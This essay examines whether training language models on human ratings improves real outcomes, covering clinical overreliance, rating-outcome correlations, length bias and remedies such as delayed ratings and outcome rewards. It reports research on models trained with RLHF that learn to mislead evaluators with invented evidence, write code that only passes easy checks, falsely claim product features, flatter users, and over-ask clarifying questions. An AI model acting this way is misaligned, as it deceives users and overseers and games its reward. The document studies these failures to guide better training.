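Clinicians who review an AI's suggestions can miss many of its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was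 wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

This is a clear case of overreliance, though the figures may not apply to patient messages. The radiologists saw a suggested category rather than a paragraph, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which may be far more than in a working system. A clinician reading a draft may also know the patient and notice a false statement about her. Still, the experiment shows that making an expert responsible for the final decision doesn't ensure that she will catch the AI's errors. It didn't test whether longer drafts make this worse, which would require planting errors in drafts of different lengths.

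### What a longer reply may do for the patient

Saving time is only one possible purpose of a draft. If a physician can send a warmer and fuller reply in the time she used to spend on a curt one, the patient may benefit. If so, the results from San Diego and the Netherlands are mildly good news, since patients received longer replies and clinicians spent almost no extra time. The ratings offer some support, especially Cavalier and colleagues' finding that AI replies had their largest advantage in how cared for people felt, which has some value in itself for a frightened patient.

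But the highly rated AI replies were much longer than those patients receive in practice. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI's replies were almost six times as long as the clinicians'. At UC San Diego, access to AI drafts made physicians' replies only about 18% longer, which adds about 38 characters, or six or seven words, to a typical reply of 214 characters. Clinicians had removed much of what the AI wrote. These slightly longer replies may not get the ratings people gave to the much longer AI replies.

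Most of the raters were also not the patients who had asked the questions. Someone reading a reply about an imaginary refill has no symptoms to worry about and doesn't have to follow the advice. The most important patient outcomes are whether people understood the reply, did what it recommended, had to write again, and got better. Studies of AI drafts have instead mostly collected ratings from patients and laypeople of satisfaction, trust, empathy, tone and usefulness.

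Researchers could also measure how replies affect patients' health. Guo and colleagues cite studies that link secure messaging with better management of diabetes and high blood pressure, although those studies didn't test AI drafts. They also cite a study in which simplified instructions for patients going home after prostate surgery were associated with fewer messages from those patients and fewer emergency visits. Simpler instructions aren't always shorter, but this result is a reason to test whether patients can use a fuller reply as well as whether they like it. Some patients may find a fuller reply harder to use. In a study by Small and others, summarized by Hu and colleagues, the AI replies that physicians judged usable were longer and more linguistically complex than clinicians' own.

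## What training on ratings does when ratings and outcomes diverge

Most of the studies so far collected ratings and outcomes for existing answers. In training, a developer uses the ratings to change how the model answers. If ratings are only weakly correlated with outcomes, training on them improves outcomes only slightly. If people also give higher ratings for something that hurts outcomes, such as unnecessary length, a model can become less useful while its ratings rise.

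### From an agreement rate to a correlation

In Planorama, users' votes picked the more helpful plan in 52.0% of maths pairs and 55.7% of trivia pairs. To estimate what training on such votes could achieve, we can convert these agreement rates into correlations. Suppose ratings and outcomes are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the average outcome changes in a straight line with the rating. The agreement rate $p$ and the correlation $r$ then satisfy

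$$p=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

To see why, we let $X$ be the difference between two answers' ratings and $Y$ the difference between their outcomes, each scaled to a standard deviation of one. We can write $Y=rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent of $X$. The point $(X,Z)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The higher-rated answer also has the better outcome when $X$ and $Y$ have the same sign. This happens in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\pi/2+\arcsin r$. Dividing their combined angle by the full circle, $2\pi$, gives the formula.

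Solving for $r$ gives a correlation of about 0.06 for maths and 0.18 for trivia. Both estimates are imprecise, since even the rough 95% interval for all 300 pairs, 48% to 60%, corresponds to correlations from −0.06 to 0.31.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to use ratings is to have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest rating. With 16 answers, the highest rating is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *Common Selection Scenarios*, an online guide to such calculations, gives the expected gain in the outcome as this figure multiplied by $r$, the correlation between ratings and outcomes.

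| Correlation between rating and outcome | Gain in rating | Gain in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (maths) | 1.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.18 (trivia) | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| 1 (ratings match outcomes perfectly) | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A gain of 0.31 standard deviations would move an average answer ahead of about 62% of the model's usual answers, and a gain of 1.77 would move it ahead of about 96%. A developer who could observe outcomes directly would gain 0.56 standard deviations by choosing the better of two answers. Using ratings that have a correlation of 0.18 with outcomes, the developer would need to choose from nearly 800 answers to get the same gain.

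RLHF changes the model instead of picking single answers, but the average outcome still improves by only $r$ times as much as the average score. RLHF's exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the answer's score. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, this raises the average score by $1/\beta$ and the average outcome by $r/\beta$. A developer can train harder by lowering $\beta$, but this doesn't change the ratio between the two gains.

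These figures probably understate how well votes track usefulness, because Planorama had only about seven attempts per plan. Random errors in measuring outcomes reduce the measured correlation to $\rho$ times the true one, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measured and true outcomes. If the study had a 70% chance of identifying the better plan in a pair, $\rho$ would be about 0.59 by the same formula. The true correlations would then be 0.11 and 0.30, and the gains 0.19 and 0.53. This correction is smaller than the earlier one for agreement rates because it assumes the study's mistakes fell mostly on close pairs, where votes are also least reliable.

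The results also depend on the assumption of bell curves. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart*, a post about why the top scorers on one measure often aren't the top scorers on another, cautions that such effects may be specific to the assumed distribution. For example, if very high ratings go mostly to answers with an impressive layout, outcomes could stop improving well before ratings do.

### When people reward length

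So far a weak correlation only makes training inefficient. To see how it could do harm, suppose that every answer has a quality $q$ and a length $L$, which are independent of each other, and that

$$\text{rating}=q+bL,\qquad \text{outcome}=q-cL$$

Here $b$ is how much people reward length and $c$ is how much length costs them, for instance in reading time or missed facts. Keeping the best-rated of 16 answers changes the average outcome by

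$$1.77\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)-bc\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}}$$

The outcome gets worse when $bc$ times the variance of length is greater than the variance of quality. The table shows two cases in which both variances are one.

| Average change from picking the best-rated of 16 | $b=0.8$, $c=0.5$ | $b=2$, $c=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1.38 | +0.79 |
| Length | +1.10 | +1.58 |
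| Outcome | +0.83 | −0.16 |

In the first case, selection still helps, but by less than half of the 1.77 it would achieve if people ignored length. In the second, the winning answers are better in quality but so much longer that users end up slightly worse off. Ratings rise by 1.77 of their own standard deviations in both cases, so a developer who looked only at ratings couldn't tell the cases apart.

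The numbers here are invented for illustration. $c$ can be negative when detail helps, as it does for the cook with a glass pan. If an extra standard deviation of length improved the outcome by 0.3, the first case would give a gain of 1.71. $b$ may also shrink as answers grow, since length mattered less in comparisons between longer answers in the French arena.

But in practice both numbers can be positive. On Planorama's trivia questions, reward models gave higher scores to plans with more steps, although people did better with fewer. In a 2023 study that Wen and colleagues summarize in the paper described below, Singhal and others trained a model on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and it produced long answers of lower quality.

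The danger is greater when quality is hard to see. Suppose raters notice only a fraction $a$ of differences in quality, so that the rating is $aq+bL$. The outcome then gets worse when $bc\,\mathrm{Var}(L)>a\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$. If $a$ is 0.3 in the first case, the gain of 0.83 becomes a loss of 0.21, even though raters reward length no more than before. The same calculation applies to any feature that raters reward but that hurts outcomes, such as unwarranted confidence or flattery.

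### An experiment where approval rose and accuracy barely did

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The study compared people's judgments of two small models before and after RLHF, so it varied the training rather than answer length.

For the reading task, Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. For the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B had to write a program that passed a set of tests, 34 on average. In both tasks the researchers knew which outputs were correct. They recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students experienced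 in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with each of two reward models, one trained on general votes from the website Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of passage. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

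| Measure | Reading, arena votes | Reading, task-specific judgments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely increased. Evaluators also became much worse at spotting wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

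Less effort doesn't explain the higher error rates. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every set-up, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues found that the original reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After training, it argued consistently for its choice, using selected or invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed simple checks. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

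Developers may miss such a change if they read only a few outputs, because the outputs can fool them too. The researchers also tried a detector based on the model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing here, though it had been almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The researchers repeated the training with a correct reward to check that the original reward was responsible. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy then improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and wrongly accepted outputs increased much less than with the original reward. The reading model had no incentive to write good explanations, and its unconvincing arguments led evaluators to say they were unsure. These results make it unlikely that RLHF itself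 caused the problem, though the researchers tested only 160 of the original 250 questions with people.

### How much of the result survives criticism

The strongest criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. In terms of the length model, the reward reflected almost no difference in quality, so training could raise the score only by making the arguments more persuasive.

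Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three set-ups, the reading task with a general reward model. They used the newer Llama 3.1 8B, gave both it and the reward model the full passage, and had Llama reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, Llama learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward increased. The original pattern may also have depended on the older model or the wording of the prompts.

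The original researchers replied in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that shortened inputs are common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, but the first is less convincing as a defence of the paper's claim to use ordinary training methods, because a developer would normally want the model to have the document it is answering questions about. One commenter on the post objects that the paper presented its set-up as natural and that other researchers cited it on that basis.

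The repeat experiment didn't involve people, though. It shows that accuracy can improve a lot when the model has the information it needs, but a model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The criticism also applies less to the programming result, because the code cut off only about a third of the task descriptions. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

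Although passing two easy tests isn't a human rating, it was a fairly good substitute for one made in a hurry. Wen and colleagues found that whether a program passed the two tests correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more closely than correctness did (0.49).

The time limit also matters. Readers had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words and would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with an important decision could read the whole passage. But Wen and colleagues point out that people who vote on public sites may take only about a minute, so real ratings may involve less checking than the experiment did. They also acknowledge that more capable evaluators might give different results.

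The age and size of the models can make this problem better or worse. A stronger model can often earn a higher rating by being right, as the repeat experiment suggests. But developers also use stronger models for harder work, where a rater may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. The most important factor is whether being right is the easiest way for the model to improve its ratings, which depends on the task as much as on the model.

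### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a different task. It studies versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B that had been trained with RLHF in an earlier experiment to satisfy users in a virtual shop. A shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as support for 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant may have information on whether the cheapest product has the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had it.

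| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the researchers report as an increase of 48%. They also found that the model's claims had drifted away from its beliefs, as estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, so the model had not simply lost factual knowledge.

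Liang and colleagues also measured how different kinds of misleading text related to the quality of purchases. True statements that left out something important were associated with worse purchases, and the association was almost twice as strong after RLHF (a coefficient of −0.89, compared with −0.49 before). Fluent text with no substance also became much more common in the shop, but it had no clear link with worse purchases. This suggests that padding harmed decisions less than misleading omissions did, although the analysis didn't count the time the padding took to read.

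The shop is close to a worst case. People immediately rated how satisfied they were with the assistant, before they could find out what they had bought, and they had no product page to check. Misleading text also increased on two other sets of questions, but only by about 4 to 10 percentage points, compared with 27 to 58 in the shop. An AI judge classified the text, and people doing the same task agreed with each other only slightly.

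### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

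A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that for each standard deviation of flattery, the main reward falls by 0.2 points and the user feedback reward rises by one point. If the developer gives user feedback a weight of 0.1, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.1 points. At a weight of 0.3, flattery raises the total by 0.1 points, so training will increase flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but they show that a signal can change a model's behaviour even if it makes up a small part of the total.

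Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its usual automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

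The company made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. It also didn't report whether users made worse decisions. Still, the account shows how checking a model with ratings can fail in the same way as training it on them, because measuring how much users like a model is a poor way to detect that it has become too agreeable.

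Chandna and colleagues distinguish users' feedback from the ratings of paid annotators, which standard RLHF uses. A developer can instruct annotators, train them and pay them to check facts. Users know more about their own needs, such as what kind of pan they own, but nobody asks them to verify an answer before they rate it. Evidence that users' feedback made a product worse therefore doesn't show that annotators' ratings would do as much harm.

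### Why developers still use ratings

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper without new experiments, argues that raters reward confident, complete answers and penalize "I don't know", so a model learns to sound as if it knows. It also claims that truth has no influence on the reward. That is too strong. Ratings are only weakly tied to the truth in some tasks, but raters do catch some mistakes. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment correctly judged about 57% to 69% of the outputs produced before RLHF, and InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 on some tasks.

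Ratings have also helped make assistants usable. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the improvement that came with ChatGPT to RLHF, though its main concern is that RLHF makes models more persuasive. Some of the evidence for this improvement is circular, because researchers often measure usability by asking people for their opinions. But a model that follows a request instead of rambling is more useful by almost any standard, and a rater can see the difference within seconds.

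Ratings probably work best when answers differ a lot in quality. Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's quality and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The better answer then gets the higher rating in about 85% of pairs if quality has a standard deviation of 2, but in only about 65% if it has a standard deviation of 0.5. Early models produced everything from nonsense to good answers, while Planorama's users were often choosing between two competent plans. The study's low agreement rates may therefore be weak evidence about how useful ratings were for improving early models, and better evidence about how much ratings can add once the obvious faults are gone.

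Another reason is that untimed experts are too expensive to judge answers on a large scale, as Wen and colleagues note. For their reading task, three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers. Four people would spend about an hour on one passage, compared with perhaps a minute for a vote on a public site.

Many requests also have no result to check. Someone who asks for help with a condolence letter wants it to sound sincere, and no test can establish whether it does, so a reader's opinion is close to the outcome itself. Ratings can also reveal harms that a narrow measure of success would miss, as students' ratings did when SMART wrote an effective but offensive memory aid.

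OpenAI still says thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests complaints may be more reliable than praise. A user who presses thumbs-down because the code crashed has already seen the answer fail, but one who presses thumbs-up on a confident medical explanation may never find out whether it was right.

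## Training on outcomes instead of ratings

Training on ratings goes wrong partly because people rate an answer before they know how it turned out. A developer can instead ask for the rating after the result is known, or reward the result itself. Researchers have tried both, mostly with small Llama models released in 2023 and 2024. They compared ways of training a model. They didn't assign people longer or shorter answers, though they recorded answer length in one experiment.

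### Rating a purchase after the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the rating. It uses a virtual shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the assistant can see the details of three products and the customer can't. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer with one essential requirement. The customer asks questions, buys a product or leaves, and then says which of two shops gave better service. It gives immediate ratings straight after the conversations, and delayed ratings after finding out whether the product it bought meets the requirement.

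In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. TV A and TV C both had 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. TV B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that TV B had 8K, and the customer bought it. If he rates the shop at this point, he will probably rate it highly because he thinks he has saved $428. If he unpacks the TV and finds no 8K, he will prefer a shop that told him the truth. The assistant trained on delayed ratings recommended TV C.

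The researchers explain the difference by what the assistant can influence. Let $a$ be the customer's choice, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U$ how well the choice serves the customer. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[U(s,a)\big],\qquad V_{\text{delayed}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,a)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $b(z)$ is what he then believes about the products, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the facts, made without access to the conversation. A false claim about 8K raises the immediate value by changing $b(z)$. The assistant can raise the delayed value only by leading the customer to a better choice. A mistake in the simulation does limited harm because nothing the assistant writes can make it bigger.

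To measure "true utility", Liang and colleagues gave a customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so TV C scores 1 and TV A scores 0.77. After RLHF on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B's customers had an average utility of −0.71, although their average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since only buying a product without the required feature scores below 0, at least 71% of customers must have done so. With delayed ratings, average utility was 0.18 and satisfaction 0.41. When the small assistant model simulated the results itself, utility was still 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

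The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who each made one imaginary purchase. Participants chose which questions to ask and saw replies that the models had generated beforehand.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
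| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a satisfaction survey then would have missed the difference in utility. That difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, so it could be quite different for other purchases.

Liang and colleagues don't report answer lengths, and their utility score doesn't count reading time. An assistant that takes 500 words to recommend TV C gets the same score as one that takes 50. Delayed ratings would discourage padding only if the padding led to a worse purchase, or if the customer still remembered being bored by it when giving the rating.

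### Paragraphs that help readers make forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write whole paragraphs with accurate statements of certainty, like those that helped people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. They rewarded the model based on how well a reader could make predictions after reading its paragraphs.

Each training example starts with a trivia question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples. The model is asked to write a paragraph about that book. A reader then sees the paragraph and the question, and divides 100% probability among the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, here *Treasure Island*.

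This reward penalizes false confidence, even if a rater might like it. Suppose the model's best guess is right 60% of the time and there is only one alternative. If the paragraph leads the reader to give the guess a 60% probability, the average reward is $0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4=-0.67$. If it leads the reader to give the guess 95%, the average falls to −1.23.

Asking people for thousands of forecasts would be expensive, so the researchers trained a program to imitate the forecasts of a larger language model and used people only in the final test. Human readers had a calibration error of 0.116 with the new model's paragraphs and 0.404 with those from a version of Llama trained to be factually correct. They were right about 60% of the time with both.

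Most of that improvement came before the model received any reward for forecasts. The researchers first had the original model write many paragraphs on each subject. Another model summarized them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries. That alone reduced readers' calibration error to 0.163 (95% interval 0.135 to 0.192), and the forecast reward then reduced it further to 0.116 (0.091 to 0.145). The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the test measures what the text conveyed, not how well people combine it with their own knowledge.

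The reward contains no term for length. In one pair of examples, about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the paragraph without confidence statements has 126 words and the one with them has 129. In the second paragraph, the model gives less detail about his career, puts a 75% probability on his having been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and is unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, though Byrne is South African. A calibrated model can still be wrong, but its stated uncertainty gives the reader a reason to check.

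### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A short question can be the most useful reply even though it answers nothing yet. To reward such replies, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The candidate then received the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$R=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{engagement}$$

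The measure of task success depends on the job, for instance whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes text that the user has to read or write, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Another AI model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, immediately wrote a complete program, but it also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences, and its final program passed every test. An AI judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the original model's program, but the reward based on later turns was much higher for CollabLLM's question.

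The researchers compared the trained model with the original one and with a version prompted to ask questions. All the users in these tests were simulated.

| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Programming: programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
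| Programming: tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Hard maths problems: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

CollabLLM wrote 18% to 30% less text than the original model and did slightly better on every task. This is good evidence that a model can write less without losing accuracy. It doesn't show that the shorter text caused the better results, because training rewarded success and brevity separately. The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative to the better of the other two versions. In maths, the gain was four percentage points.

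Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model, a saving of about three minutes given the study's average of 28 minutes per conversation. They were also 17.6% more satisfied. Time is a real outcome, but only the writers themselves rated the quality of their documents. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, which may have limited how much time an efficient assistant could save.

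Training a model to ask questions can also make it ask too many. On a separate test that mixed ambiguous and clear questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, so users with clear questions would lose time more often.

### Tutors and the next right answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained an AI maths tutor by rewarding it when the student was likely to answer the next question correctly. Tutors' choices seem to matter for this, since Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) found in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* that a tutor's strategy was highly indicative of how students did.

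For each point in a dialogue, Scarlatos and colleagues collected replies from human tutors and three language models. A prediction model estimated the chance $y$ that the student would respond correctly to each reply, and GPT-4o gave the reply a score $r$ for good teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score was

$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. DPO training on pairs that differed by more than 0.1 then taught Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring reply. The trained tutor's replies had an average predicted chance of success of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its teaching score was about the same as GPT-4o's.

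The study used dialogues with students simulated by GPT-3.5 rather than real students, and it measured the gain with the same model that had supplied the training signal. That model was fairly good at predicting the simulated students, with a discrimination score of 0.76. But when two university students ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06) or with the model's (0.08). On average, the two did rank the trained tutor first, which is mildly encouraging.

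Scarlatos and colleagues note that human tutors' replies were often better than GPT-4o's at eliciting correct answers because they were concise. In the paper's main example, the trained tutor's reply has about 45 words and GPT-4o's has about 55, but one example isn't enough to tell whether training generally shortened replies.

### Real and simulated users in 2026

Developers now have more data from real users, but most of it doesn't measure task results. *WildReward* (2026) extracted 186,000 instances of feedback from people's conversations with chatbots and trained a reward model on them. Like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this feedback shows how users reacted but often not whether the answer worked.

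*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial chat models trained with a reward that combines a preference model with predictions of user behaviour. The developers relied mainly on the preference model because they found the behavioural data noisy even after heavy filtering. They were trying to make the models more engaging, and users can be engaged without getting anything done.

METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5, described earlier, measured how quickly real people finished a research task, but it evaluated models and didn't train them. Tests with simulated users are much easier to run. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant learns from a simulated user's ratings after each turn. An AI judge then checks its answers to 1,024 tasks against lists of 10 to 12 specific requirements. Polish helps an answer less on a checklist than on a general rating,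 but an answer can still meet the requirements without helping a person.

How far to trust a simulated user depends on what it has to imitate. Finding a stated probability in a paragraph is easy, and Band and colleagues measured similar calibration errors with simulated readers (0.108) and real ones (0.116). Buying a product after reading a recommendation is also fairly easy to imitate. In a separate check of the shop, the simulated customer made the same choices as people 95% of the time and preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios, though ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. Whether a struggling student will understand a hint is much harder to predict. A simulated user may also have endless patience, and an assistant trained on it would then not learn that people stop reading.

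### What outcomes cost and how models can exploit them

Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation in their user study. Ten thousand such conversations would cost $100,000 and take participants about 4,700 hours, while 10,000 votes at a minute each would take about 170 hours. Some outcomes also arrive too late to be practical, such as what students remember the next term.

Single outcomes are also noisy, as Planorama's seven attempts per plan showed, but this noise is less harmful than a bias. If luck helps good and bad answers equally, it cancels out over enough attempts, and training still moves in the right direction. A preference for length remains however many votes the developer collects. Noisy outcomes are therefore worth having if the developer can collect enough of them, which may be difficult.

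More money won't help if the developer measures the wrong outcome. In the virtual shop, one customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on delayed ratings mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Because its racks were adjustable and the customer never learned of the cheaper one, the customer had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method. Delayed ratings penalize the assistant for false claims about the product a customer bought, but not for failing to mention an alternative.

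The tutor could also exploit its reward by asking easier questions, which raise the chance of a right answer even if the student learns little. In one example, a student was working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o explained the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the student's predicted chance of answering correctly was 0.59. The trained tutor instead asked "how much is $50 divided by 2?" and the predicted chance was 0.84. That question may be good teaching, because the student had missed that step, but a student who divides 50 by 2 may learn nothing about profit. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching score partly to discourage this kind of exploitation, and they call for later work to measure whether students master the material.

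Success can also be hard to define. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested recent assistants with simulated users planning trips. The task reward was the share of requested items for which the assistant recorded a choice, multiplied by the average quality of those choices. Quality varied little between models, so the reward mostly measured how readily an assistant recorded choices. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 38.4. But one type of user wanted a reason before any irrevocable choice, and an assistant that paused to give one could lose points. Models with higher task rewards tended to do slightly worse at meeting users' needs. The researchers left the travel reward out of their overall comparison, but training on it would have produced an assistant that books too soon.

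### The objection that this is paternalistic

A developer who trains on outcomes may seem to be overruling people who prefer longer answers. This objection is strongest where people value something the outcome doesn't measure. A patient may want a warm reply even if a curt one leads to the same treatment, and someone asking about Jupiter may enjoy three extra facts. The shop's utility score has the same problem, because it penalizes a customer who would gladly pay more than necessary for a nicer TV.

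The objection is much weaker when the preference rests on a mistake. The customer who rated the shop highly for selling him TV B wanted 8K, so an assistant that tells him the truth serves his own goal. RLHS is also less paternalistic than it first appears, because the reward is still the customer's opinion, formed with more information. But when training rewards correct forecasts or maths answers, the developer picks the goal. That seems acceptable for a tutor people use to learn, but harder to justify for a general assistant whose users want many things.

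Developers can also keep ratings as one signal among several, as the researchers did when they combined votes, scores and learning to train SMART. In the tutor experiment, putting more weight on predicted correctness generally raised it and lowered the teaching score, but weights of 0.5 to 0.75 kept most of both. Raising the weight from 0.75 to 1 did not raise predicted correctness further, so including the teaching score at 0.75 sacrificed almost no predicted correctness.

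A developer who keeps ratings in training still has to decide how much they should count. If they count enough, the preference for padding returns, and if they count only a little, the developer is still overruling users to some extent. Developers can reduce this conflict by letting people ask for what they want. A cook who asks for the full explanation should get it, even if the average cook does better with 60 words.

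### Taking length out of the reward

An easier remedy, which needs no new data from users, keeps the ratings and removes the effect of length. The developer estimates how much each extra word adds to the reward model's score, then subtracts that amount. Arenas make a similar correction, called style control, in their rankings.

If length had nothing to do with quality, as in the earlier calculation where ratings equalled $q+bL$, subtracting $bL$ would leave exactly $q$. But answers often get longer because they contain more useful information. Suppose that an answer has a basic quality $u$, an amount of useful detail $d$ and an amount of padding $p$, all independent with a variance of one, and that its length is $d+p$. Raters can't tell detail from padding, so

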